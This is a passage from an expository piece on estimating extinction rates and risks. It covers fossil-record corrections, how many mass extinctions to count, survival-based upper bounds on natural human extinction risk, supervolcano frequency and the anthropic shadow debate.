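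The standard correction puts a confidence interval on the end date. Suppose there are 10 fossils of a species, spread over 2 million years, and the species really lasted E million years after the oldest of them. If each of the other nine was equally likely to come from any moment in that time, the chance that all nine would fall within the first 2 million years is

(2/E)^9.

This chance shrinks as E grows, and reaches 5 percent at E = 2.79. The 95 percent interval therefore extends about 0.8 million years past the last fossil. For n finds spread over a range R, at confidence level C, the formula is

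extension = R × [(1 − C)^(−1/(n − 1)) − 1].

*Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* (Marshall, 2019) gives this method for dating a group's first appearance, and the same method works for dating its extinction. The best single estimate places the extinction one average gap between finds, here about 0.2 million years, after the last known fossil.

The length of the extension depends heavily on the number of finds. Over the same 2 million years, 100 finds would give an extension of 60,000 years, 5 finds 2.2 million, and 2 finds 38 million, which is too long to be useful. The formula cannot be used with a single find. *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* presents a newer method that uses the family tree of the whole group and can date the extinction of a lineage known from one fossil.

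The formula also assumes that fossils are equally likely to turn up from any part of a species' existence, which is rarely true. Marshall gives the example of *Mellita*, a genus of sand dollars (flat sea urchins) with at least 10 fossil sites on the Atlantic coast of the United States. The oldest fossil is about 4 million years old, and the formula puts the limit for the genus's origin at about 5 million years ago. But *Mellita* lives only on sand, and much of the older rock there either formed from mud or is missing. Measuring by the thickness of the sandstone moves the limit back to about 10 million years ago.

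### A test on species that are still alive

Nawrot, Scarponi and colleagues (2018), in *Stratigraphic signatures of mass extinctions*, tested these corrections on living species by supposing that a catastrophe had killed them all today, so the true extinction date was known. They drilled four cores through the top 40 metres of sediment on Italy's Po coastal plain and identified 38,093 specimens of 119 mollusc species, all of which still live in the region. In a perfect record, all 119 species would reach the top of the sediment, but only six did.

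The last fossils of the other species bunched at certain depths, which looked like separate waves of extinction, instead of thinning out gradually as the Signor–Lipps effect predicts. This happened partly because deeper-water species left each site when the sea there became shallower. Rare species also turned up mostly in layers dense with shells, so their last fossils clustered there.

A standard test wrongly rejected a single simultaneous extinction in three of the four cores. The usual 95 percent intervals, which should miss the true end date for about 5 percent of species, missed it for 44 to 79 percent, depending on the core. Allowing for each species' preferred environment reduced the misses to between 0 and 52 percent, but this required detailed knowledge of living animals, and nobody has comparable knowledge of trilobites.

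Four cores from one plain are a small sample, and combining many sites reduces the problem. But Marshall reports that in every mass extinction except the end-Cretaceous, the last fossils cluster at the kinds of levels where changes in sea level or gaps in the rock would produce false pulses of extinction. An incomplete record can therefore make an extinction look more gradual or more sudden than it was.

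Palaeontologists disagree even about whether the end-Cretaceous extinction, which killed all dinosaurs except birds, had one phase or two. *Macrofossil evidence for a rapid and severe Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction in Antarctica* (2016) drew on more than 6,000 mollusc fossils and found one sharp event. *Recognition of a likely two phased extinction at the K-Pg boundary* (2017) found two phases in Antarctica, but its method assumes that fossils are equally easy to find at every level. The paper acknowledged that the rock layers could have influenced the result. This is a serious reservation because methods with the same assumption found false extinction pulses in the Po Plain test.

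### Why rates over short and long intervals differ

Uncertain dates also make it hard to say how fast species died out. Suppose that 1,000 species live on Earth at any time, with new ones replacing those lost. Over a million years, 100 species die out, all within a single millennium. That millennium contains 1 million species-years, so its rate is 100 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). The full million years contain 1,000 million species-years, so the rate over that period is 0.1 E/MSY. The two rates differ by a factor of 1,000, and the lower one is no higher than some estimates of the background extinction rate.

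The last stage of the Triassic may have lasted 7 million years, but the loss of ocean oxygen that seems to have caused the mass extinction at its end took only about 50,000. Marshall concludes that the true extinction rate was probably about 100 times the average rate for the stage, and that comparing such averages with modern rates is not meaningful.

Barnosky and colleagues collected the possible durations of all five mass extinctions. The rates in the last column come from the survival formula e^(−μt), assuming that no new species form.

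| Mass extinction | Species lost | Possible duration | Implied E/MSY |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician, about 445 million years ago | 86% | 1.9 to 3.3 million years | 0.6–1.0 |
| Late Devonian, 370 to 360 million | 75% | 2 to 29 million years | 0.05–0.7 |
| End-Permian, 252 million | 96% | 160,000 to 2.8 million years | 1.1–20 |
| End-Triassic, 201 million | 80% | 600,000 to 8.3 million years | 0.2–2.7 |
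| End-Cretaceous, 66 million | 76% | Less than a year to 2.5 million years | 0.6 to over 1 million |

Every rate in the table except the upper figure for the end-Cretaceous is below the 30 E/MSY of birds since 1500. The end-Permian extinction, the worst in the record, was clearly more severe than the loss of the dodo and a few hundred other birds, but its rate is averaged over at least 160,000 years and the bird rate over only 500. Most of the Permian losses may have come in a few short bursts, when the rate was much higher than the average.

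Barnosky and colleagues asked whether recent extinction rates for mammals were unusual for intervals of the same length. Rates varied more over shorter intervals. For intervals shorter than a thousand years, the most common rate was zero, but the highest recent rates were 24 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) over a thousand years and 693 E/MSY over a single year. They judged recent rates too high to be normal variation for any interval length. But they had no well-dated extinctions from between about 50,000 and 1 million years ago, so the normal range for short intervals is partly guesswork.

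They also made an argument that doesn't depend on short-term fossil rates. In the past 500 years, 80 of 5,570 mammal species died out, a rate of about 29 E/MSY. A million years contains 2,000 periods of 500 years. If the long-run average was 1.8 E/MSY, the fossil estimate, then at most 126 of those periods (6.3 percent) could have been as bad as the latest one, and only if no mammal species died out in the others. This limits how common such periods could have been but doesn't rule them out.

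Tobias Andermann and colleagues, in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (2020), studied the 351 mammal species known to have died out in the past 126,000 years. They estimated how long each species probably survived after its last known fossil, given how often its fossils turn up. They then used a statistical model to find when the extinction rate changed, rather than dividing the period into fixed intervals. A constant extinction rate fitted the record poorly, and the best-supported model had four increases, the first between 64,000 and 32,000 years ago and the latest between 180 and 120 years ago.

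Andermann and colleagues estimate that the current rate is about 1,700 times the rate 126,000 years ago, with a 95 percent range of 1,200 to 2,300. At the current rate, 351 extinctions would take 810 years. At the starting rate, they would take 1.75 million years. These figures avoid comparing centuries with millions of years, but the starting rate is suspiciously low. It is about 0.04 E/MSY, or one mammal species every 4,000 years worldwide, while the fossil average of Barnosky and colleagues is more than 40 times higher. Correcting the dates of known species cannot account for small mammals that died out 100,000 years ago and left no known fossils. If there were many of them, the true multiple is well below 1,700.

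### Five mass extinctions, or one, or eighteen

The standard list of "Big Five" mass extinctions goes back to 1982, when David Raup and Jack Sepkoski counted the families of marine animals that disappeared in each of 76 geological stages. The losses in a few stages were so much higher than in the rest that they seemed to be a different kind of event, perhaps with different causes.

Marshall's review covers later work on that finding. Raup and Sepkoski had assumed that extinction rates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Quinn soon objected that a family survives a long period only by surviving each shorter period within it, so the chances multiply. Multiplied chances tend to produce a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Quinn showed that this distribution fitted the data much better, and none of the five extinctions stood out under it.

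Raup and Sepkoski also counted families lost per million years. Researchers now use the share of families lost, since a period with few families has few to lose. By that measure, several intervals in the Cambrian and early Ordovician had higher extinction rates than most of the Big Five. New groups were forming so quickly then that total diversity hardly fell.

Two later analyses corrected for missing fossils, using different methods and databases. Both found sharper extinction peaks than the raw counts, which had used last fossils to date extinctions and so spread each event back over one or two earlier stages. Both also found long periods with almost no extinction. The Big Five remained the largest events since the early Ordovician, but extinction sizes formed a continuum, with no gap below the Big Five. Marshall thinks one could defend any number from a "Big One" (the end-Permian) to about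 a "Big Dozen". The agreement between the two analyses is good evidence for the overall pattern, at least for marine animals that fossilise well.

The 75 percent threshold does not justify counting five mass extinctions. Marshall points out that researchers had already chosen the five on other grounds when they began describing them by that figure. The figure is also an estimate, because researchers mostly count fossil genera and have to convert those counts into species. A more careful conversion lowers the estimated end-Permian loss from as much as 96 percent to 81 percent, and the end-Permian is then the only one of the five above the threshold.

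Hatfield and colleagues cite a count of 18 mass extinctions that includes every clear peak in extinction, and say that only three stand out by size alone. Marshall would not treat even those three as a separate category, because the size gap between the largest events and the rest appears only in data uncorrected for missing fossils.

The choice changes any base rate that someone takes from the list. The following figures assume a constant hazard over 540 million years:

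| Mass extinctions counted | Average time between them | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 million years | 1 in 5.4 million |
| 3 | 180 million years | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 5 | 108 million years | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 12 | 45 million years | 1 in 450,000 |
| 18 | 30 million years | 1 in 300,000 |

With only five events, chance also adds uncertainty. If mass extinctions occur at random, a count of five is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 per 540 million years. The range of counts under defensible definitions is wider, from 1 to 18, so an estimate that starts from five and includes only the usual margin of error leaves out the larger uncertainty.

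All these chances are tiny, so the choice hardly matters for natural mass extinctions in the coming century. It is doubtful that the class applies to extinctions caused by people. The five extinctions have different proposed causes, including ice ages, the spread of land plants, volcanic eruptions and an asteroid. They also differ in their effects. The end-Ordovician extinction removed 57 percent of marine genera but had almost no lasting ecological consequences, so it would not be on the list if extinctions were ranked by ecological damage.

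If large and small extinctions belong to one continuous distribution, the many small ones can help estimate how often large ones happen, so the estimate doesn't have to rely on five cases. Raup later fitted a single curve to extinctions of all sizes, but he still felt that the record gave a strong impression of two kinds. Marshall says most palaeontologists would agree, because the traits that protect a group in ordinary times often fail to protect it in the largest events. Extinction sizes can still follow a smooth curve if different species are at risk in small and large events.

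### Estimating extinction from survivors

For groups with few fossils, biologists turn to family trees built from the DNA of living species. These trees contain only surviving lineages, but in principle they still hold some evidence of extinct ones. Extinction has had much less time to remove new branches than old ones, so a tree of survivors should show an apparent burst of branching near the present. A higher extinction rate should make the burst larger.

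In practice, a recent slowdown in the formation of new species can easily cancel out the burst and make extinction seem close to zero. Survivorship bias can create the appearance of such a slowdown, because groups that happened to branch quickly at the start were more likely to survive to the present and be available for study.

The background rate of 0.1 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) was estimated partly from evolutionary trees of living species. If extinction rates estimated from such trees are biased towards zero, that bias would exaggerate how far modern rates exceed the background rate.

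In *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models*, Do Rosario Petrucci, May and Heath (2025) tested extinction-rate estimates on simulated evolutionary trees, for which they knew the true rates. They ran 100 simulations in each of four scenarios, stopping each simulation when 100 species were alive. In most scenarios the true extinction rate was 0.03 per species per unit of time. When they analysed only the living species, the estimates clustered very close to zero.

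They then added simulated fossils. At the lowest rate of fossil formation they tried, only about one extinct species in four would leave any fossil, yet this was enough to centre the estimates on the true value. More fossils made the estimates more accurate still. An earlier study had found that fossils helped very little, but it had estimated combinations of the extinction rate and the rate at which species form. The rate at which species form can be estimated quite well from living species, which can hide a poor estimate of the extinction rate. The pattern was similar when do Rosario Petrucci and colleagues converted their own results into the same combinations.

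The simulations favoured the method because the researchers supplied the correct tree, with every living species on it, and fossils formed at a constant rate, which the Po Plain cores show is unrealistic. Even with fossils, the model often attributes differences in extinction or species formation to unrelated traits. The method also requires at least some fossils. For soft-bodied animals that leave almost none, biologists must still choose between an estimate biased towards zero and a rate borrowed from another group.

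## What 200,000 years of human survival says about natural extinction

Palaeontologists can estimate how often mammal species die out because many have, but for *Homo sapiens* the record contains only a length of time without extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that length of time to work out how high the natural risk could be. It counts as natural any danger that our distant ancestors also faced, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. Long survival is evidence about all these hazards at once, including any undiscovered ones, which a sum of the known hazards would leave out.

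### From survival time to an upper bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant extinction hazard μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups fairly well. The likelihood of a given μ is the chance of surviving for t years at that hazard, e^(−μt). Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so they set t to 200,000. A species has an 82 percent chance of lasting that long if the hazard is 1 in a million a year, but a chance of only e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million, if the hazard is 1 in 10,000 a year.

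To get a bound, they choose a likelihood L so low that they are willing to reject any rate that falls below it, and solve for μ:

μ = −ln(L) / t.

For L = 1 in 10 this gives 2.3/200,000, or 1 in 87,000 a year. For L = 1 in a million it gives 13.8/200,000, or 1 in 14,000 a year. Counting survival from an earlier date lowers both bounds.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Bound at L = 1 in 10, per year | Per century | Bound at L = 1 in a million, per year | Per century |
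|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 430 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

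Strictly, L is a relative likelihood, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year. Survival is almost certain at the baseline, so the comparison hardly changes the numbers. A relative likelihood of one in a million means that humans were a million times less likely to last this long at a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year than at the baseline. It is not the probability that the true rate is that high, which also depends on a prior. The two numbers coincide if the prior treats every rate as equally likely. Someone who started out 1,000 to 1 in favor of the higher rate over the baseline would end up 1,000 to 1 against it. It is hard to think of a sensible prior that would leave such a high rate plausible, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call this bound almost guaranteed.

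The evidence for the 1 in 87,000 bound is much weaker. One in ten species with that extinction rate would last as long as we have, and someone who initially thought that rate and the baseline were equally likely would still give that rate a 9 percent chance after taking our survival into account.

Both figures are upper limits. For an estimate, the version of Laplace's rule that does not depend on the length of a trial can be used. After 2,000 centuries without extinction, it puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 2,001. Toby Ord, one of the three researchers, says the chance is something less than 1 in 2,000 in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72* of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) applies another formula for events that have never happened, 1/(3n), and gets about 2 in a million a year, or 1 in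 6,000 per century. With a record this long, the two formulas differ only by a factor of three.

### How long observers take to appear

A species can study its own survival record only if it has survived. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every species that worked out its own age would find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, denies that this selection effect biases estimates of risk, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the worry seriously and tried to measure how much bias it could cause.

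They treat the arrival of observers, meaning beings able to study their own past, as a random event independent of extinction. They then count only the lineages in which observers arrive first. Their four models make different assumptions about the wait:

- Observers arrive in a single step that is equally likely in any year, such as a chance mutation that makes language possible.
- They arrive in a single step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
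- They arrive after several steps in sequence, such as tools, then language, then writing.
- They arrive after a fixed time, with no element of chance.

In the first model, observers arrive at a constant rate θ, and the corrected likelihood is

e^(−μt) × [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))].

If observers arrive quickly, θ is large, the bracket is close to 1 and no correction is needed. The bracket grows as θ shrinks, but it never exceeds 1 + μt. At a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year that limit is about 15, so the likelihood rises from 1 in a million to at most 15 in a million. Even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear, the stricter bound rises only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 and the softer one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, both by less than a factor of two.

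A long record of survival is evidence against a high extinction hazard even when observers are rare. Suppose that species last 1,000 years on average and that observers take a million years on average to appear. Nearly every species then dies out without producing any. In the few exceptions, observers appear after only about 1,000 years on average, even though the process is slow, because the species that needed longer are already extinct. These species then last about another 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a record of a few thousand years at most, far short of 200,000 years.

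The argument works only if some species can produce observers early. In the fourth model, no species can produce observers before a fixed time τ, so the corrected likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)). If τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. A hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year then has a likelihood of 61 percent instead of 1 in 485 million. The second and third models behave in nearly the same way if the chance of observers rises steeply enough or if there are enough steps.

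Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model because it doesn't allow for science developing early by luck. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, surviving for 200,000 years is already very unlikely. They put the chance at 1 in 200 million, slightly higher than the formula gives. Anyone who thinks we survived against those odds must also think that science was even less likely to develop within the first 10,000 years, which the researchers consider far too confident. The third model would need about 16 steps to make a record like ours typical at a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, and observers would then have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years.

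They also cite some archaeological evidence that modern behaviour did not develop on a fixed timetable. Behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago. However, art and stone tools are a very different kind of evidence from dated fossils.

Climate may have restricted the timing further. Baum notes that the warm period of the past 10,000 years may have been crucial for civilisation, and that humans had lived through only one earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. If science could develop only in a warm period, it had only two opportunities, but the earlier one is enough for the argument to hold. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a 1 in 36,000 chance of surviving from the end of the first warm period to the start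 of the second. Most species that produced scientists would therefore have done so in the first, unless civilisation was tens of thousands of times less likely to arise then.

### Checks against other species and disasters

Whether another mammal species died out ten million years ago has almost no bearing on whether humans exist today to study it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compared their bounds with extinction rates that depend much less on human survival.

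| Evidence | Implied risk per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species in the fossil record, 0.4 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 5,600 |
| Hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives), median duration 620,000 to 970,000 years | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 9,000 |
| Mass extinctions, 5 to 18 in 541 million years | 1 in 108 million to 1 in 30 million | 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 300,000 |

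The hominin figures assume a constant hazard. The shorter duration comes directly from the fossils, and the longer one allows for gaps in the record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, so surviving for 200,000 years is not unusual in our genus.

All these rates are below the two bounds for *Homo sapiens*, but the highest mammal rate, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is above the softer bound for the genus. At that rate, a lineage would have only a 2.7 percent chance of lasting 2 million years, so human ancestors were either safer than that or somewhat lucky. Humans have a large population, a wide range and a varied diet, which tend to protect a species, but large bodies and slow reproduction sometimes raise its risk.

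The comparison with mass extinctions is a weak test of the bound of 1 in 14,000 per year. Even 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years give a rate about 2,000 times lower, so the bound could be far wrong and still be consistent with that rate. Also, most species die out between mass extinctions rather than during them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also looked at individual hazards. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and supernovae close enough to be dangerous occur about once every 100 million. Only very large volcanic eruptions come near the bound of 1 in 14,000 per year. One estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, which the researchers describe as exceeding their bound, although it is slightly below it. This discrepancy matters little, because an eruption of that size would not necessarily threaten human extinction.

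### Species or genus

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, cites only the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000 a year. This is also the least secure of the four softer bounds, because of the choice of reference class.

The genus *Homo* has survived for 2 million years because at least one of its species was always alive, but *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all died out during that time. Several species spread over different regions are harder to eliminate than one, and only *Homo sapiens* remains, so the past survival of the genus may overstate how safe we are. However, some of the extinct species probably died out because of competition from our own lineage, a danger we do not face in the same form.

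The choice of starting point also introduces survivorship bias. Every living species has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the beginning of life. Counting that whole line as a survival record would make extinction look almost impossible for any species alive today, yet about 99 percent of all species that have existed are extinct. The record therefore has to start later, and the origin of our species is easier to defend as a starting point than the origin of our genus.

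The fixed-time model is also harder to dismiss for the 2-million-year record of *Homo*. Early members of the genus had smaller brains, so the claim that they could not have developed science within 10,000 years is not obviously overconfident. If the necessary evolution took a fixed 1.8 million years, survival through those years is no evidence about the hazard, and the remaining 200,000 years give the same bounds as the record of *Homo sapiens* alone.

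The mammal and hominin extinction rates are better evidence of a low natural risk than the genus bound. They come from species that died out, and they put the risk at roughly 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 25,000 per century. The record of *Homo sapiens* is consistent with these rates, but we could not derive such low figures from it without a prior.

### Whether natural hazards have grown

The bounds apply to the present only if natural hazards are no more dangerous now than they were over the past 200,000 years. Ord thinks they are probably less dangerous. For about 130,000 of those years humans lived only in Africa, so a disaster affecting that one continent might have threatened them all. They now live on many continents, grow many kinds of crops and have much better technology.

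This assumption is hardest to defend for infectious disease. In 2018 David Manheim argued that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than earlier analyses suggested. Those analyses took the near absence of such pandemics from the historical record as evidence that they are rare, but Manheim objected that the record is biased and that the risk changes over time. As Baum recounts, an ancient disease could have killed an entire isolated group without reaching anyone else and left no clear archaeological trace. The same disease might now spread around the world by air travel. Larger human populations also have more contact with wildlife, and factory farms give diseases another route into humans. Baum concludes that human history is compatible with even a high present risk of extinction from natural pandemics.

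Archaeologists are beginning to find some of these lost outbreaks. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports plague DNA in 18 of 46 people from prehistoric groups that lived about 5,500 years ago, a higher share than in some medieval plague pits. The result supports Manheim's suggestion that severe epidemics could strike early communities and leave little visible evidence. It does not show that any of those diseases could have killed everyone if people had been better connected.

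Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes University of Oxford work suggesting that frequent travel may also protect people by spreading milder infections, which leave them with some immunity to deadlier ones. That immunity would not help much against a disease unlike anything already in circulation, but medicine and quarantine might. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Such a pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and either kill or sterilise almost all of them.

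The bound is still of some use for testing high estimates. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must explain how modern conditions made it at least 14 times more likely to do so, by the strictest bound for *Homo sapiens*, or 870 times, by the softer bound for the genus. But a much smaller risk would still matter. Baum cites an estimate that a pandemic killing at least 0.1 percent of the world's population has a 1.6 percent chance of happening each year. If one in 8,000 of those pandemics ended in extinction, the risk from pandemics alone would equal his figure of 2 in a million per year for all natural causes. Nobody has enough data to say whether the true fraction is higher or lower.

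Baum extends the objection to other hazards. A solar storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems. A similar storm would have harmed almost nobody for most of human history, but today it could do trillions of dollars of damage by disabling power grids and satellites. He also found seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor explosion prompted some kind of military reaction. A government could mistake a future explosion for a nuclear attack.

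Most of Baum's examples concern the collapse of civilisation, which he considers potentially almost as serious as extinction in the long run. The survival record contains very little evidence about collapse, because civilisation did not exist for most of the 200,000 years. His argument is a good reason not to dismiss natural disasters, but a much weaker reason to raise estimates of the probability that an asteroid or a volcano kills everyone.

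### Risks our ancestors never faced

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their bounds do not cover new dangers such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or human-caused climate change. The short track record of these dangers does not show that they are large. Baum's formula gives a probability of about 0.4 percent a year for a catastrophe from nuclear weapons, about 2,000 times his figure for natural extinction. The difference arises only because nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years when he wrote, while humans had survived natural risks for 200,000. The formula would give a similarly high probability for any recent invention, even a harmless one.

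The researchers nevertheless think that human-made risks are probably greater. They point out that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their bound of 1 in 14,000. This calculation is more an illustration than a measurement, because it multiplies one man's judgement by a fraction chosen for the example.

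In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord combined the survival argument with his own judgement of newer dangers. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. His estimates included these:

| Source | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural risks, not counting pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
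| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord leaves pandemics out of the natural total because he accepts that human activity may have made them more dangerous. In effect, he counts a risk as natural only if the survival argument applies to it, so the natural total is low partly because of how he defines "natural". The survival argument also applies only to extinction, while his table includes other permanent losses of humanity's prospects.

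Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is over 300 times higher than his estimate for natural ones. He told Wiblin and colleagues that evolution favours diseases that spread, not necessarily ones that kill their hosts, whereas someone designing a weapon might be trying to kill as many people as possible. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford estimated a smaller difference. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives their median estimates for extinction by 2100 as 0.05 percent from a natural pandemic and 2 percent from an engineered one. The survey was informal, and its figure for natural pandemics, 1 in 2,000, is five times Ord's.

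For AI, Ord gave a 50 percent chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20 percent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10. Neither number comes from a count of past cases. *Extinction of the human species* notes Ord's warning that his figures are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude".

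An error of that size would not reverse his ranking of AI above natural risks, because a tenth of his AI estimate is still 100 times his natural total. But the 200,000-year record has almost no effect on his combined figure of 1 in 6. If the risks are independent, raising natural risk to the 1 in 140 per century that the strictest bound allows would add about half a percentage point to the total, while halving the AI estimate would subtract more than four.

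## Supervolcanoes, and whether fatal events are hidden from us

In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) estimate an interval of 17,000 years between very large eruptions. This is much shorter than the previous estimate, largely because they correct for unrecorded old eruptions.

Ordinary missing data can make the past look safer than it was, and researchers disagree about whether the anthropic shadow does too.

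### Eruptions missing from the record

An eruption's magnitude depends on the mass of material it throws out, and each whole step on the scale means ten times as much material. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it throws out at least a trillion tonnes. The largest eruption of the past 100,000 years was Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, with a magnitude of 9.1.

Rougier and colleagues started with a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. The running total rises slowly at first and much faster towards the present. It would rise in a straight line if volcanoes erupted at a steady rate and geologists knew of every eruption. The record is most likely missing many older eruptions, because their traces have disappeared or nobody has found them yet. For each range of sizes, the researchers judged by eye when the record became complete and ignored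 everything earlier. This left mostly eruptions from the past 2,000 years, although they kept the full 100,000 years for magnitudes of 7.5 and above.

They also noticed that the recorded magnitudes clustered at whole numbers, partly because the database gave 163 eruptions a whole-number magnitude, such as 6.0, when the original source had named only a broad category, such as 6.0 to 6.9. Rounding down makes large eruptions look rarer. After dealing with both problems, they fitted a smooth curve to the frequencies of all sizes, so that data on common eruptions could help estimate the rate of rare ones.

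| Estimate for super-eruptions | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate, from 2004 | 45,000 to 714,000 years | 1 in 450 to 1 in 7,140 |
| Rougier and colleagues | 17,000 years (95% range 5,200 to 48,000) | 1 in 170 (1 in 52 to 1 in 480) |

The earlier estimate used 42 super-eruptions from the past 36 million years. Much of the evidence from so long ago has probably been lost, which would make the interval between eruptions look too long. Correcting a record can also make disasters look less frequent. For eruptions of magnitude 7 or more, Rougier and colleagues estimate an interval of 1,200 years, compared with around 400 in several earlier studies. They suspect that rounded magnitudes partly explain the shorter estimates.

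The new figure for super-eruptions depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The database has only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, and the curve implies about three times as many. The researchers conclude that up to about eight more remain unidentified. This is plausible because the record has long gaps at these sizes. But the mismatch could also mean that the curve is wrong, for example because the largest eruptions have different causes from smaller ones.

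Antarctic ice provides a partial check on the land record. Large eruptions send sulphur high into the atmosphere, and some of it falls on the ice sheet. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, counted the sulphur spikes in an ice core. They found 3.4 eruptions of magnitude 6.5 or more per thousand years, and 0.78 of magnitude 7 or more. The corrected figures from land deposits were 2.75 and 0.8. The rate stayed roughly steady over the 200,000 years, which supports the assumption of a constant hazard.

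The agreement is reassuring but less precise than it looks, because Wolff and colleagues matched sulphur to magnitude using only four known eruptions, all of them tropical. The ice also cannot confirm the rate of super-eruptions, because sulphur is a poor guide to an eruption's size. The largest sulphur spike from around the time of Toba is only the sixteenth largest in the core.

### The anthropic shadow

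Better fieldwork can find some of the eruptions missing from the record, but it can't find one that killed everyone, because nobody would be here to look. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this biases estimates of risk downwards, on top of any bias caused by erosion. It used a simple model that Ćirković had presented in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

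In the model, an eruption happens during some period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Imagine 100 planets like Earth, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. On 50 of them there is no eruption and everyone survives. On the other 50 there is an eruption, and people survive on only five. That leaves 55 planets with people, of which five, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. In general, the share of survivors with an eruption in their past is

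PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The true probability of an eruption is 50 percent, which is 5.5 times the 9 percent that survivors estimate. The factor is larger for rarer eruptions, approaching 1/Q, or 10 in this example. As Q falls towards zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence" in the historical record as a guide to events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

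They thought the bias would affect any hazard that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, is poorly understood, and has a frequency estimated mainly from records on Earth. Their main examples were supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts. As a possible illustration, they plotted the sizes of known impact craters against their ages and found no very large recent craters. The plot is weak evidence, because big impacts are rare and the recent past is short, so the same gap would probably appear even if no impact had ever threatened anyone.

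They proposed looking for evidence that does not depend on our survival. For example, astronomers can count nearby asteroids directly and estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies. This is good advice whether or not the shadow exists, because a telescope survey is also unaffected by the ordinary loss of old craters.

### The fishing net, the centenarians and the barking dog

The philosopher Thomas rejects this argument because he thinks people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

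Thomas tests this with a case he calls Supervolcano. Before each generation of people, an eruption happens with an unknown chance P, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, uses the geological record to work out how often eruptions have happened so far, none of them fatal. Thomas argues that Jack should estimate P from that frequency, just as he would estimate the bias of a coin from the share of heads in a long run of flips.

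The argument for a shadow gets much of its appeal from analogies, such as one with a fishing net, but that analogy depends on whether the net's existence is itself informative. Suppose Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns nothing about smaller fish from her catch, because the net could not have caught them. Jack seems to learn nothing about fatal eruptions from his record for the same reason. But if Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

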